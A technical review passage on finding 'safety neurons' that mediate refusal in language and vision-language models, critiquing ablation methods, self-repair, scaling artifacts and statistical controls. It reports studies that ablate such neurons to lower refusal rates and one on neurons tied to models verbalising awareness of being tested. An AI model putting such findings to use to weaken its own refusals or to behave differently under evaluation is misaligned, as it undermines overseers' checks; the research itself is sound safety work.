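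Comparing refused with answered harmful prompts doesn't fully control for harmfulness, because the refused ones are probably more harmful on average. One could instead sample several replies to the same prompt and compare the refusals with the answers. The prompt's activations are then identical in both groups, so any difference must come from the replies. The main confounder is then the wording of refusals.

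### Refusal phrases

Scores that target refusal words, like those of Eswar and colleagues, can be high for neurons that affect only the wording of a reply. The same problem arises when researchers measure the effect of an ablation by searching replies for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) therefore adds a safety score from a separate classifier to its phrase search.

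*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* shows how large this error can be. It replaced the activations of its text safety neurons with averages and counted refusals on 200 new harmful questions, once by phrase search and once with GPT-4o as the judge. Averaged over the ten models, refusals fell by 24.6 percentage points according to phrase search and 10.1 points according to GPT-4o. In Gemma-4-31B, they fell by 23.5 and 2.0 points, so the neurons mostly affected how the model worded its refusals.

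The paper divides the change in judged refusals by the change in phrase count, and a ratio near 1 indicates an effect on the decision. On a second set of 472 requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. The paper concludes that the decision was affected in eight of the ten models, but one of those eight had a ratio of 0.37, meaning that phrases disappeared nearly three times as often as refusals did. The ratio also depends on the prompts, since Gemma's was 0.09 on the first set and 0.97 on the second.

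### Depth in the network

The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the change that accompanies refusal had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Chu and colleagues project each neuron's write onto such a change without first scaling the change to length one. With the lengths above, a neuron that adds 1 along the direction would score 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. A single ranking of all layers would then consist mostly of late neurons, even if early and late neurons affected refusal equally.

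The growth also varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations in Llama-3-8B rise gradually to between 30 and 40 in the last layers, while those in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000. A single fixed threshold on activation or write size therefore could not suit both models.

Standardizing the scores within each layer removes this effect, but every layer then has some high-scoring neurons, even if refusal doesn't depend on that layer. Ranking weights within each row similarly selects some from every row. Reporting the ranking with and without standardization shows how much a claim about the neurons' location depends on this choice. Comparing the neurons with random ones from the same layers is a better way to test the neurons themselves.

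### Zeroing a neuron that is never zero

A neuron's activation on prompt $x$ is an average plus a deviation, $a(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, setting the output to zero removes both terms, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. Zeroing a nearly constant neuron may therefore break the model, but replacing its activation with the average will change almost nothing. The result of replacement is more relevant to refusal, because a constant activation carries no information about which requests to refuse, although it doesn't show that the model would work without the neuron.

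Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds of ablation on one scale. They take two matched prompts on which a neuron has activations $a$ and $a'$, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$. Setting the neuron to $v$ on the first prompt amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two prompts' activations, and −1 sets it to the other prompt's activation. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a harmful prompt and 4 on its harmless partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −5, which moves it five times as far past the midpoint as a swap would. Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts brings it close to the midpoint overall, but when a pair's activations are nearly equal, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose.

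The choice between zeros and averages matters less when the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammar accuracy from the two kinds of ablation. The drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered arithmetic performance by 60.2 percent with zeros and 55.4 percent with averages. The case for averages is therefore strongest for neurons with large constant activations. Scoring by write size or Wanda also tends to select these neurons.

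Averages have problems too. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports more variable results with averages than with zeros, and uses zeros. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that even copying a natural value into a single neuron can create an unnatural combination of activations. If two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can both occur, but copying one coordinate across gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can trigger computations that never run on real text.

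It is safest to repeat the test with several replacement values, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary activation value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the same neurons' activations with zeros, averages and values from matched prompts, and its main conclusion held with all three.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also make an important neuron look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. They expected the predicted token's logit to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if the replacement harmed later layers. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the direct contribution. When they removed an attention layer with a large contribution,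 a later attention layer contributed more.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct contribution. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of the repair comes from normalization, which divides the final stream by a factor $S$ that grows with its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. If $z$ is the original logit and $c$ the head's contribution, the change is about

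$$\Delta z=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)z-\frac{S}{S'}\,c$$

With a logit of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2 percent change in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, and they advise against zero ablation because it changes the stream's length most.

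Another part of the repair comes from neurons that cancel what earlier components wrote, which can also make projection scores too high. Removing a head also removes this cancellation, so the logit falls by less than the head's contribution. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one mechanism could explain all of it.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that one can. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin between the two answers. They then varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other components:

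$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 counterweights always oppose the main neurons' signal, so removing the signal removes their opposition. For example, a component with $\mathrm{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-2$ contributes −1 in the unmodified model and +1 at the midpoint, a change that looks like a backup switching on.

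This result covers single-word answers, where normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect. It may not transfer to refusals that span many tokens. If it does transfer, a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a high-scoring refusal neuron is unimportant. Holding later components at their original values during the ablation would show whether the neuron makes a direct contribution whose loss they normally compensate for.

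### Three rounds of testing with 300 controls

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026) tries to address most of these artifacts in one design. Its candidates are single outputs of the gate matrix, the up matrix and the attention block, so one hidden unit can count twice. For text, it uses 900 harmful requests and 900 harmless instructions, each labelled by whether the model refused or complied. A phrase search identifies refusals, and GPT-4o rechecks the replies that the search counts as compliant.

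A classifier and a standardized activation difference then give each candidate a score. The screen keeps a candidate if its score lies more than three standard deviations from its layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, about 0.25 percent of a pool of somewhat under a million. A normal distribution has 0.27 percent of its values beyond three standard deviations. As with *SEAL*'s cut-off, noise would have produced a similar number, so the evidence for safety neurons has to come from the next step.

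In that step, the researchers patch in each candidate's average from harmless requests and record the drop in refusal probability over 250 harmful requests. The 300 layer-matched controls, which come from outside the candidate pool, get the same treatment. If the controls' effects have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a candidate with effect $e$ gets

$$Z=\frac{e-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad p=1-\Phi(Z)$$

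where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then corrects for multiple testing. It sorts the $p$-values of $m$ tests and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/m$. Accepting those $k$ candidates keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5 percent. The candidate must also have the same sign in both steps.

The researchers hold the confirmed neurons at their average activations and repeat the whole search twice to find neurons hidden by self-repair. The table gives the number of neurons confirmed.

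| Model | Text, round 1 | Text, round 2 | Text, round 3 | Text, total | Images, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 105 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 48 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 | 26 | 11 | 92 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 10 | 13 | 73 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 100 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 130 | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 11 | 11 | 82 | 5 |
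| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 | 21 | 13 | 77 | 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 123 | 0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 51 | 0 |

The search budget partly determines these counts, because each round tests only the 500 highest-ranked candidates. At most 1,500 neurons could pass, or about 0.2 percent of the pool. Every model had the same budget, which may explain why the counts are similar in small and large models. The paper instead concludes from this similarity that size doesn't determine how concentrated safety is. The budget also weakens the case for backups, because some neurons confirmed in later rounds may have just missed the first 500. Patching them in the unmodified model would settle this, since a true backup should have little effect there.

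### Can 300 controls support the p-values?

With 500 tests, a neuron can pass alone only if its $p$-value is at most 0.05/500, or 0.0001, which corresponds to a $Z$ of 3.72. But 300 controls are too few to estimate how often an unimportant neuron has an effect that large. Counting the controls that do at least as well as a candidate gives a $p$-value no smaller than 1/301, or 0.0033. That value passes the correction only if at least 34 candidates have $p$-values that small, since $0.05\times34/500=0.0034$.

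All ten first rounds for text confirmed at least 34 neurons, so counting could in principle support them. Only one of the 20 later rounds confirmed that many, and no image round confirmed more than five. Unless many other candidates passed the correction and then failed the sign check, these smaller results depend on the assumption that the controls' effects follow a normal curve out to one case in 10,000.

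That assumption is doubtful. *Calibrated concept profiles* found that the effects of its random neuron sets had long tails, because a few sets included neurons the model depends on. The spread of these effects kept growing with more draws. Suppose the effects of single neurons followed a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of long tails. About 0.38 percent of unimportant neurons would then lie beyond 3.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 percent under a normal distribution. Among 500 candidates, that would give about two false discoveries instead of 0.05.

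A rough bound on false discoveries doesn't require the normal curve. If none of the 300 controls reaches the cut-off, the true rate at which such neurons reach it is probably below 1 percent, which allows up to five false discoveries in 500 tests. Five would matter little in a round that confirms 76 neurons, but they could be most of a round that confirms 7. Getting a $p$-value of 0.0001 by counting would take 9,999 controls, or about 2.5 million runs of the model per round at 250 requests each. Testing fewer candidates would reduce the number of controls needed. *Calibrated concept profiles* compares each of its 16 concepts with 320 random sets, and the smallest possible $p$-value, 1/321, is just under the 0.05/16 that its correction requires.

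More controls would not fix two other weaknesses. First, the candidates were screened for large activation differences, so replacing their activations with averages from harmless requests probably changes them more than it changes the controls. Controls should match the candidates in the size of this change as well as in layer. Second, the refusal measure adds up the probabilities of the first tokens of 17 refusal phrases, ten of which begin with "I". A neuron could therefore pass just by making the model more likely to start its reply with "I".

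The image neurons seem to track the subject matter of the images rather than refusal. In the eight models that had any, replacing these neurons' activations lowered refusals of similar images by 2.8 to 40 percentage points. On images from other sources, the change was under 4 points in seven of the eight. One dataset supplied 82.5 percent of the harmful images, and the paper suggests that the neurons respond to surface features of the images. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had no image neurons, but this shows little because the model refused only 5.7 percent of the harmful images.

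### A comparison with 1,000 random draws

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) avoids the problem of tiny $p$-values by testing a whole set of neurons at once. It compares how often its test-awareness neurons align with the refusal direction against how often neurons in 1,000 layer-matched random sets do.

Among the top 1,000 neurons, 6 were strongly aligned, compared with about 1 in a typical random set. Among the top 30,000, the figures were 111 and about 27. At each of the five sizes tested, no random set had as many strongly aligned neurons as the selected set, which gives the smallest possible $p$-value, 0.001. Multiplying by five to correct for the five sizes raises it to only 0.005. The draws took little compute because the cosines depend only on the weights and the direction, so the model didn't have to run again.

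The design also rules out some of the artifacts. Cosine ignores the sizes of activations and weights, and the random sets are matched by layer. Refusal phrases are an unlikely explanation, since only 3 of the 147 sentences used to select the neurons contained explicit refusal wording. But only 111 neurons were aligned, 0.37 percent of their set, and the average absolute cosine was 0.0128, compared with 0.0120 in the random sets.

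Tests that run the model take too much compute to repeat for 1,000 random draws, but the same paper shows why random controls matter even when the replacement values are averages. It measured how far an intervention lowered the reading on a residual-stream direction that separates test-like from ordinary prompts. Replacing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the reading on prompts by 1.98, while replacing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the effect could come from disturbing so many neurons at once. With 1,000 neurons, the drops were 0.34 for selected neurons and 0.07 for random ones.

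### Artifacts and controls

| Artifact | Scores or tests most exposed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or very large activations | Write size, Wanda, SNIP, change score between models | Subtract harmless prompts; divide by the standard deviation |
| Large weights | Weight size, Wanda, write size | Compare with a ranking by weight alone; match random neurons by write size |
| Harmful subject matter | Activation difference, projection, set difference | Compare refused with answered harmful prompts; test on prompts from another source |
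| Refusal phrases | SNIP on refusals, IG and LRP with refusal words as the target, projection onto a direction taken from replies | Have a judge read whole replies |
| Depth | Write size, Wanda totals, projection onto an unscaled direction | Standardize within layers; draw random neurons from the same layers |
| Zeroing a neuron that is never zero | Any score checked by zero ablation; SNIP, which estimates the effect of zeroing a weight | Repeat with averages and with values from matched prompts |
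| Self-repair | Any single-component ablation, which can miss a real effect | Ablate groups; hold later components at their original values |
| Too few controls for the number of tests | Any search that tests neurons one by one | Test fewer candidates or whole sets; use enough random draws to count |
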